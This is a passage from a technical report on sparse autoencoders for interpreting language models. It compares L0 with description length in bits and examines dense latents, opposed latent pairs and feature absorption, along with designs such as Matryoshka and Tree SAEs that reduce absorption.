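If A and B ever occur together, the split dictionary has the lower L0, but it doesn't always take fewer bits. The paper plots the boundary between the cases where it does and those where it doesn't. The numbers below come from applying the paper's formulas to features that are each present in 10 percent of samples.

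| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | L0 | Index bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (chance level) | Plain | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1 percent | Split | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8 percent | Plain | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8 percent | Split | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it lengthens the code when the features are independent and shortens it when they nearly always occur together. The two dictionaries have equal code lengths when about 2.5 percent of samples contain both features, which is a quarter of the samples that contain A. A fairly mild correlation is therefore enough for splitting to shorten the code.

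The differences come entirely from encoding each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations: neither feature, A alone, B alone, and both. A sender who encoded the whole pattern at once would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.938 when the features are independent and 0.680 when they occur together 8 percent of the time. Splitting helps in the second case because the joint latent captures a correlation that is lost when the plain dictionary's latents are encoded separately. The boundary therefore depends on independent additivity, the condition that a reader should be able to consider latents one at a time. *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) instead tries to measure the bits needed for whole patterns of active latents, in a different kind of autoencoder.

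The result changes again if each active latent also needs v bits to encode its strength. With independent features, the plain dictionary then takes 0.938 + 0.20v bits and the split one takes 0.954 + 0.19v, so splitting takes fewer bits once v exceeds about 1.6. At 7 bits per strength, the totals are 2.34 for the plain dictionary and 2.28 for the split one. The threshold barely changes for rarer features, and is about 1.5 bits when A and B are each present in 1 percent of samples. At realistic precision, splitting therefore seems to take fewer bits even when the features are independent.

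But strengths need bits only if they vary, and one latent can represent two varying features only if their strengths vary together. If A has a strength of 1 and B a strength of 2, the joint latent does best by giving both a strength of 1.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The sender could correct this by also switching on the latent for B, but then two latents are active, as many as without the joint latent. For features whose strengths vary independently, the split dictionary therefore has either a larger error or no advantage in L0. The bit count discourages splitting most clearly when features are independent and either on or off.

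In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a result for features whose strengths do vary freely. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a true dictionary, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They also consider only dictionaries in which no small group of directions can cancel out, which rules out including A, B and their sum when several latents can fire at once. Under these conditions, any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least K active latents, and one with fewer entries than the true dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

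In this idealised case, L0 and bits agree when both are measured on the most demanding activations. A wider dictionary needs more bits per index and at least as many latents. A narrower one would have to halve the bits per latent to make up for using twice as many. If the true dictionary had 2²⁰ entries and each strength took 7 bits, the narrower dictionary would need fewer than about 91 entries, which is far too few for a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. However, real SAEs only approximate their inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out reversals like the one between 50 and 45 active latents.

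Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with some 4,000 latents had matches in every wider dictionary, up to 131,000 latents. Most features therefore seem to survive as the dictionary grows, although a wider dictionary could keep its latent for A and still add one for A and B together.

### Who reports bits in 2025 and 2026

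Few SAE papers report description length in bits. The most complete recent count is by Fel and colleagues, who add up the bits needed for the indices, the strengths, the decoder and the reconstruction error. They applied this count to 288 trained dictionaries, and they identify the indices as the largest part. They calculate the index bits from the number of possible sets of active blocks, which treats all blocks as equally likely to fire. They measure each block's firing rate but use it only for the strengths, so their count of index bits is still too high wherever the rates are unequal.

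Wu and Zhu report message size in bytes. With four active latents per vector, their SAE reduces a message from 2,052 kilobytes to 16, and the average accuracy on seven tasks barely changes. They state that they don't estimate entropy. They also don't credit the SAE with the whole saving, because only 18 of the message's 1,026 vectors hold meaningful content, and sending just those at 16 bits per number would take 18 kilobytes without any SAE.

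*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) computes the entropy of SAE latents' shares of the total activation over a dataset, then converts it into an effective number of features. If 100 latents have equal shares, the result is 100, whether one or 50 of them fire per token. The measure can therefore indicate how many features a layer represents, but not how many bits it takes to describe an activation.

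Other papers use terms from information theory for counts of latents. Mencattini and colleagues call L0 the rate, and Peng and colleagues use "description length" for K, the maximum number of active features.

Most papers that propose a new SAE still report L0 and fidelity instead of bits. When they compare SAEs of the same width at nearly the same L0, as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* does, counting bits would change the result only if the SAEs differ in precision or in how unevenly their latents fire.

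## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Most SAEs have a few dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. For the same L0, dense latents need fewer index bits (the bits that specify which latents are on) than rare latents do. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as do 500 latents that each fire on one token in 1,000. But the sender needs 1 bit per token to say whether the first latent is on, and about 5.7 bits to say which of the 500 are. A latent that is always on adds 1 to L0 but needs no index bits, because the receiver already knows it is on.

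Encoding the strengths at 7 bits each adds 3.5 bits per token to both options. The totals become 4.5 and 9.2 bits per token, and the ratio between them falls from nearly six to about two.

| Share of tokens on which the latent fires | Index bits per unit of L0 | Total bits per unit of L0, with 7-bit strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 7.0 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 percent | 4.7 | 11.7 |
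| 1 percent | 8.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 11.4 | 18.4 |

A dense latent's strength may also vary more than a rare one's and so need more bits. But the latent that fires half the time would need about 16 bits per strength to use as many bits in total as the 500 rare ones, so its strengths would have to span a range several hundred times wider at the same rounding.

SAEs with the same L0 can differ a lot in how often their latents fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types of SAE at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.24 percent of tokens in the paper's gradient-based SAEs, 0.43 percent in TopK SAEs and 1.10 percent in end-to-end SAEs. But the gradient-based SAEs also had the most latents that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens.

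### Are dense latents artefacts of training?

Many researchers couldn't interpret dense latents, so they suspected that these latents were a fault of training. When Anthropic compared types of SAE in 2024, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 100 had dozens of latents that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Dense latents looked less worrying at low L0, so Anthropic advised training sparser SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found evidence that L0 is already too low in most published SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

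Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in their SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every SAE, and both are easy to understand. One fired more as the text went on and was active on about 40 percent of tokens, while the other fired more towards the beginning and was active on about 35 percent. But the ten densest latents often included two with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense of these always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that optimisation had failed and that the less dense latent cancelled spurious activity in the other.

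Two latents can cancel each other only if they fire on the same token. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires on the same tokens as they do. If the same is true of the GPT-2 SAEs, something other than cancelling must explain the pairs.

The best evidence against the artefact view is a retraining experiment. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't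 remove dense latents, whose number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

This shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it is weaker evidence that they match features the model uses. The control removed the same number of latents, but not necessarily the same amount of variance. Also, any direction in which activations vary a lot on most tokens would probably lead to a dense latent. Showing that the latents are features requires finding out what they do.

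### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents, into six classes.

| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text at all depths |
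| Context binding | More than 75 percent of successful changes of topic when steering | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length in ten directions with little direct effect on the output | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful words | Predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
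| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Most layers |

Position latents are perhaps the most convincing class, because a model always needs a rough estimate of its position in a sentence to predict a full stop. The paragraph latents that Sun and colleagues examined did not respond to newlines inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks.

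The nullspace latents probably help set the model's confidence. Before the model computes its output, it rescales the activation to a standard length. A large component in directions that barely affect the output makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and the predictions become less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents, the entropy of the predictions fell, and the effect was much smaller if they held the rescaling fixed. About 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25 are nullspace latents. Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the class may have more than one function.

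Context-binding latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the activation towards one latent or the other while the model wrote a continuation, and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the comparison was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents may work like registers that hold the current topic, although they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to name.

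Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents. That share is somewhat generous because it includes the latents along the principal component, which belong to a class but are generally not easy to interpret. They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so some of these may still be artefacts.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similar success rate in interpreting dense features from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of rebuilding an activation. Anthropic examined the ten densest features and found plausible interpretations for six, many of them concerned with grammar or tokenization, such as commas and newlines. The transcoder had 30 million features, enough to split a dense feature into many narrower ones, yet the dense ones remained.

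### What an opposed pair costs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs because activations in most SAEs can't be negative. If a quantity swings above and below its average, one latent can represent the upward swings and another with the opposite direction can represent the downward ones. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score that is close to 1 when another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Most latents that fire on over 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, and the trend held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for GPT-2 and Gemma. The transcoder's dense features didn't form such pairs, but Anthropic sees no reason to expect them to, since they describe transformations rather than positions along an axis.

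*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that an SAE with non-negative strengths and a weak sparsity penalty does best to give one latent to a variable that is active less than half the time, and an opposed pair to one that is active more often. A calculation with the L1 penalty gives the same threshold. The decoder's fixed offset can supply a constant, so the latents only have to encode each value's distance from it, and the average distance is smallest when the constant is the median. If a variable is never negative and is zero more than half the time, its median is zero and every deviation is upward. If it is zero less often, the median is above zero and the deviations go both ways.

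With an L0 penalty, a pair of latents helps for a slightly different reason. A single latent with a suitable offset could track a quantity that varies above and below its average, but it would always be on, giving an L0 of 1. With a pair, both latents can be off when the quantity is near its average. If the quantity is normally distributed and both are off within half a standard deviation of the average, L0 falls to 0.62 and the added error is only about 3 percent of the quantity's variance.

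An SAE with signed strengths would need only one latent. Suppose the quantity is above its average on half of all tokens and below it on the other half. These are the costs at 7 bits per strength:

| | L0 | Index bits | Strength bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| One signed latent | 1 | 0 | 8 (with the sign) | 8 |

L0 is the same, but the pair takes one more bit. Exactly one of its latents is always on, so the state of one determines the state of the other, and a sender who encodes them separately uses bits on both. This waste almost disappears when both latents are often off. If each fires on 20 percent of tokens, and never together, the waste is only 0.07 bits. The pair also uses two dictionary entries.

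*AbsTopK* (2025) therefore keeps the k strengths that are largest in absolute value, so that an axis such as male to female can occupy one latent. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses signed latents, and compares them with non-negative SAEs of the same width and twice the width. The double-width comparison matters because one signed latent can encode what would take two non-negative latents. But a signed latent isn't always easier to explain. In the layer 12 pair, the casino and the search for a buyer need separate descriptions even if one latent encodes both.

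### Training dense latents away

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so it doesn't matter to an L0 penalty whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest almost never. They added a term for the square of each rate:

$$\text{penalty} \propto \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

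Here p_i is again the share of tokens on which latent i fires. The penalty is close to L0 when p_i is well below the chosen rate p_0, and the squared term dominates when p_i is well above it. If p_0 is 10 percent, a latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3, while the 500 rare latents incur about 0.5 in total. The order is reversed for index bits, which were 1 for the dense latent and 5.7 for the rare ones. At a given L0, index bits are lowest when firing rates are very uneven, so training on index bits would encourage dense latents even more than training on L0 does.

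In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the firing rates of other latents mostly unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than for ordinary JumpReLU SAEs but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on interpretability is less certain. Automated scores averaged over latents showed no clear pattern, but dense latents are too rare to affect that average much. In the original JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06 percent of latents were dense, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain less than one on average. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each latent's score by how often it fires, which better reflects the active latents someone would see on a typical token. On this measure, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, although Gated SAEs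 scored best at low L0.

Smith and colleagues don't claim the method is an improvement. Some dense latents may be meaningful, and the penalty may merely split up those that aren't. If it replaced a latent that fires on half of tokens with five that each fire on a different tenth, L0 would stay at 0.5, but the index bits would rise from 1 to about 2.3. The five might also be no easier to understand than the original.

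In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The reader argued that the usual sparsity loss at least relates to description length, whereas nothing explains why the spread of firing rates should matter. One of the researchers replied that an ad hoc training method is fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do. Given the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the objection to removing *all* dense latents looks right, but it doesn't justify keeping the ones nobody can explain.

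### Dense latents on the frontier plot

Dense latents affect a comparison most when L0 is low. Suppose two SAEs have the same error and an L0 of 20. In the first, every latent fires on 0.1 percent of tokens. In the second, ten latents each fire on half of all tokens, contributing 5 to L0, and the rest fire on 0.1 percent. With 7-bit strengths, the first SAE takes about 368 bits per token and the second about 321, or 13 percent less. The second would still take fewer bits if its L0 were 22, although it would then look worse on the frontier plot. At an L0 of 200, the same ten latents would save only about 1 percent.

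Sun and colleagues report that 21 alphabet latents make up 20 percent of the dense latents in the layer 25 SAE, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. Each dense latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the SAE's L0.

In the example, leaving dense latents out of L0 is about as inaccurate as counting them in full. It would reduce the second SAE's L0 from 20 to 15, but the first SAE would have an L0 of about 17.4 at the same 321 bits. Leaving them out would also make the measure easy to exploit, because an SAE could reconstruct an activation perfectly with a few thousand latents that are always on and still have an adjusted L0 of zero.

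The exception is a latent that is always on at nearly the same strength. It acts like the decoder's fixed offset, which L0 never counts, so it is reasonable to leave it out of L0 too. Sun and colleagues report that some dense latents point in nearly the same direction as the offset, but one would have to check that their strengths are steady. For other dense latents, it is better to keep the full L0 and report the firing rates or the bits beside it.

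Newer SAEs may owe some of their advantage on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier to dense latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested that Gated SAEs, which have fewer dense latents, might be close to the best frontier possible without them. The later results with the squared penalty suggest otherwise, since JumpReLU kept most of its advantage after losing its dense latents.

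### Cheap in bits but hard to explain

Dense latents take few bits per activation, but this doesn't make them easy to understand. A model's own neurons are the extreme case, since they are always on and need no bits to indicate which ones are active.

Most of the information in a dense latent is in how strongly it fires. Strength accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 bits for the latent that fires half the time, but only 3.5 of the 9.2 bits for the 500 rare latents together. People usually explain a latent by describing the texts on which it fires, which works well for a rare latent but leaves out most of what a dense one conveys. A context-binding latent is even harder to explain, because its few bits can't be interpreted without knowing the rest of the text.

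The directions of dense latents may also be partly arbitrary. If several latents are always on, an SAE can replace them with others that span the same subspace, adjust the strengths and the offset, and reconstruct equally well. This leaves L0 unchanged and the index bits at zero. The workshop paper found a similar pattern across training runs with different random initializations, where the dense subspace was stable but the individual dense latents varied. The bits for strengths, however, depend on the directions. If activity is roughly Gaussian and the directions are orthogonal, these bits are lowest along the principal components, but the latents that Sun and colleagues found along the first principal component were among the hardest to interpret.

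## Specific latents that take over from general ones

A dense latent is hard to explain because it fires so often. Other latents mislead people by failing to fire on some inputs that match their labels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found many such failures in latents for the first letter of a word and called the cause "feature absorption".

A Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent, number 6510, that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another latent, number 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

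Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the part of the general feature that this latent had absorbed.

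Someone who looked only at texts where latent 6510 fires would miss the gap. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that absorption makes a latent an unreliable detector of its concept.

### How to detect absorption

First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier applied directly to the activation. The probe tests whether the activation contains the first-letter information, independently of the SAE.

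They then looked for absorption in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They start with the single latent that best predicts it and add another only if this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splitting, as in one SAE with separate latents for capital and lowercase L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents stay off.
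3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer for these words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the most important latent points slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and leads the next latent by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's output scores.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The rate is probably too low, because it misses words for which several latents jointly carry the spelling information and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

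Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench to include partial absorption and groups of absorbing latents. They measure how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of switching latents off, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. The revised measure works at every layer but no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed part. Rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

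### Rates by width and L0

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. The rate had no obvious pattern across layers.

So the two changes that usually improve a dictionary's place on the frontier plot, more latents and fewer of them active, also increase absorption. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Raising L0 helped them catch more of the right words but also made them fire on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal,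 because the best L0 differed between letters. These values are also well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for layer 12, using groups of 16 latents and a wider range of concepts.

### Why absorption lowers the sparsity loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can make the code sparser without any loss of accuracy. Let f₁ be a general feature and f₂ a specific one that appears only when f₁ does. Both have strength 1 and are at right angles. The SAE has no biases, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

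$$\begin{aligned}
\text{latent 1:}\quad & \text{encoder } f_1 - \delta f_2, && \text{decoder } f_1\\
\text{latent 2:}\quad & \text{encoder } f_2, && \text{decoder } f_2 + \delta f_1
\end{aligned}$$

With δ = 0, each latent stands for one feature. With δ = 1, latent 1 stays off whenever f₂ is present, and latent 2 writes both features. Only three activations are possible:

| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Sum of code values |
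|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ | 2 − δ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If both features are present in a share p of samples and f₁ is alone in a share q, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

$$q + p\,(2 - \delta)$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the training loss is lowest at full absorption. The mixing of correlated features described earlier occurs when an SAE has too few latents or too low an L0, but here the SAE has a latent for each feature and could activate both.

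The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, which trainers usually prevent. If its length stays at 1, latent 2 has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The sum of activations for f₁ + f₂ then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still there. A penalty on L0 itself doesn't change until absorption is complete, because both latents stay on until δ reaches 1. L0 then falls from 2 to 1 on these samples.

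Experiments with synthetic data agree with the proof. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features and recovered all of them when they appeared independently. When one feature could appear only with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature and still recovered the other two. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, did the same on 12 features, because absorption leaves room for another active latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

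Absorption was only partial when the general feature's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. This corrected the specific latent's output, which can contain the two features only in a fixed ratio. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent stopped firing.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that hierarchies of concepts can also create partial minima with absorption, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss. This may explain why careful training doesn't get rid of absorption.

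### Whether counting bits removes the incentive

Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss the same situation with "animal" and "bird". Every bird is an animal, so an ordinary SAE might learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals. The two never fire together, and the bird latent's direction includes whatever birds share with other animals. This is complete absorption, although they don't use the term.

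The alternative is a tree with a latent for "animal" and one for "bird" that can fire only when "animal" does. The sender first says whether "animal" is on and mentions "bird" only if it is. With p_A for the share of samples with an animal, p_B for the share with a bird, and p_{B|A} for the share of animals that are birds, the two dictionaries need

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{separate latents:}\quad & H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) \text{ bits}, && L_0 = p_A\\
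\text{tree:}\quad & H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B|A}) \text{ bits}, && L_0 = p_A + p_B
\end{aligned}$$

The paper gives the tree's L0 as p_A + p_{B|A}, but the expected number of active latents is p_A + p_B, because "bird" is active in a fraction p_B of all samples. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the tree always has a higher L0 and takes fewer bits. They conclude that minimising bits can favour a hierarchy that minimising L0 would reject.

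The paper gives no numerical example, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas. They assume that animals appear in 20 percent of samples and birds in 10 percent. They also show how many bits the tree needs if the sender encodes each latent separately, and the totals including 7 bits for each active latent's strength.

| Dictionary and code | L0 | Index bits | Total with 7-bit strengths |
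|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.2 | 0.938 | 2.34 |
| Tree, "bird" sent only when "animal" is on | 0.3 | 0.922 | 3.02 |
| Tree, each latent encoded separately | 0.3 | 1.191 | 3.29 |

The tree takes only 0.016 fewer index bits per sample, and only if the code uses the hierarchy. A sender who encoded the latents jointly would need 0.922 bits with either dictionary, so the saving comes from the code rather than from better latents, as in the earlier example of splitting A and B.

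If the sender encodes each latent separately, as one normally would for an ordinary SAE, absorption gives a clearly shorter description for any general feature present in at most half of all samples. This is because absorption makes the general latent fire less often and leaves the specific latent's firing rate unchanged. Nearly all the latents in a language model's SAE fire on at most half of samples.

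The strengths matter even more, because the tree has an extra active latent for every bird and loses its advantage once each strength takes more than about 0.16 bits. For a rare word such as "short", under a general latent that fires on 5 percent of tokens, the tree saves only about 0.07 index bits each time the word appears but uses 7 bits for the extra strength.

A better code could save some of these bits. If the strengths of "animal" and "bird" always rise and fall together, the receiver can infer one from the other, and the tree's total falls to about 2.32 bits, just below that of the separate latents. If the two strengths vary independently, the separate latents lose their advantage in L0, as the split dictionary for A and B did.

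Counting bits therefore doesn't generally remove the incentive for absorption. It does when latents are either on or off or their strengths are predictable, and when the code accounts for the hierarchy. With separate codes and 7-bit strengths, the bit count favours the same dictionary as L0.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A more direct remedy is to change what the SAE has to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. If M is the set of cut-offs and x̂_m the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

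$$\text{training loss} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

plus the usual small term to revive dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five cut-offs, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Their example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent usually comes early and the "Lily" latent late. If the general latent stayed off on "Lily", the smaller reconstructions, which exclude the late latent, would miss the female component of the activation, and the error in each would add to the loss. Bussmann and colleagues found that their Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact while also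 learning one for "Lily".

On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Its explained variance was 70 percent, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK. BatchTopK used three latents on average to represent each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. On the frontier plot, the Matryoshka SAE looks slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues expected this, because the nested losses rule out some of the ways an SAE can use fewer active latents. The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50 percent longer to train.

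*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use a Matryoshka loss, so Google has since accepted this drawback in a major public release.

The evidence for a general improvement is weaker than the fall from 0.49 to 0.05 suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this result concerns only first letters, and that experiments on board-game models, whose true features are known, didn't distinguish Matryoshka from other designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested losses don't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

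### Tree SAEs

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. It divides the latents into levels and assigns most latents below the first level to a parent at a higher level. A child can fire only if its parent does, so it can't replace that parent. For each level, the latents at that level and above must also reconstruct the activation together, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method regularly moves dead children to parents whose activations still have large errors.

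Cao and colleagues compared four designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents. Their results appear below with those of Bussmann and colleagues.

| Setting | SAE | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | 0.49 | 72 percent of variance |
| Gemma 2 2B, L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | 0.05 | 70 percent of variance |
| GPT-2 small, L0 of 32 to 80 | Tree | Lower than TopK, similar to Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka |
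| GPT-2 small, L0 varies by input | Matching Pursuit | Higher than TopK | Best of the four |

The Matching Pursuit result repeats the pattern in *SynthSAEBench*, where the design that reconstructed best was poor at recovering the true features. The Tree SAE, however, had less absorption than TopK and reconstructed better at the same L0. If this holds for larger models, reducing absorption doesn't have to worsen reconstruction at a given sparsity.

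A Tree SAE could also save bits that L0 doesn't measure, though Cao and colleagues don't calculate description length. In the two-level version with an L0 of 32, about 26 of the 6,144 first-level latents and 6 of the 18,432 second-level latents are active. Identifying 6 of 18,432 latents takes about 76 bits. If every first-level latent had three children, the 26 active parents would leave only 78 candidates, and identifying 6 of those would take about 28 bits. The real saving is probably smaller, because the method assigns more children to parents that fire often.

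A parent latent that is forced to fire with its child can still be unrelated to it in meaning. In one of Cao and colleagues' Tree SAEs, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fires weakly whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" does. They therefore also check whether the parent's direction helps to reconstruct the child's concept. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that passed this check than the other designs did, but some Tree SAE pairs still failed. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

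Other designs reduce absorption too. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent can fire only when two earlier units are both active, and versions of this design had lower absorption than TopK and Matryoshka baselines. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to BatchTopK and reports the lowest absorption among methods with high reconstruction fidelity. That comparison leaves out Matryoshka SAEs because they reconstruct less well, so the sparsity-reconstruction frontier still determines which designs are compared.

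### Whether absorption is a fault

Absorption can also look like a sensible way to write a description. A reader who sees that "bird" is active already knows that an animal is present, so activating "animal" as well adds nothing. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could allow absorption and use it to recover hierarchies, since it leaves a recognisable difference between a latent's encoder and decoder.

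Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a general or a specific code is cheaper. They use "absorption" for the opposite case, in which a general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose k specific features are active, each the sum of a shared direction and its own part of length α. Using one latent for each costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the general latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

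$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active features and 1.33 for four. When only one feature is active, as in the "short" and "bird" cases, there is no threshold, and a specific latent that includes the general direction gives a lower loss at any penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that specific directions can have the same effect as general ones. In Pythia 160M, adding a specific direction to the activation raised the model's score for the general category by the same median amount as adding the general direction.

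These results are better evidence that absorption is efficient than that it is readable. When a general latent is off, the reader can't conclude that the concept is absent without checking every latent that might have absorbed part of it. This matters most to someone who relies on a single latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour. The gaps also lengthen the explanation, because an accurate label for latent 6510 would have to be "starts with S" followed by a list of exceptions, including "short".

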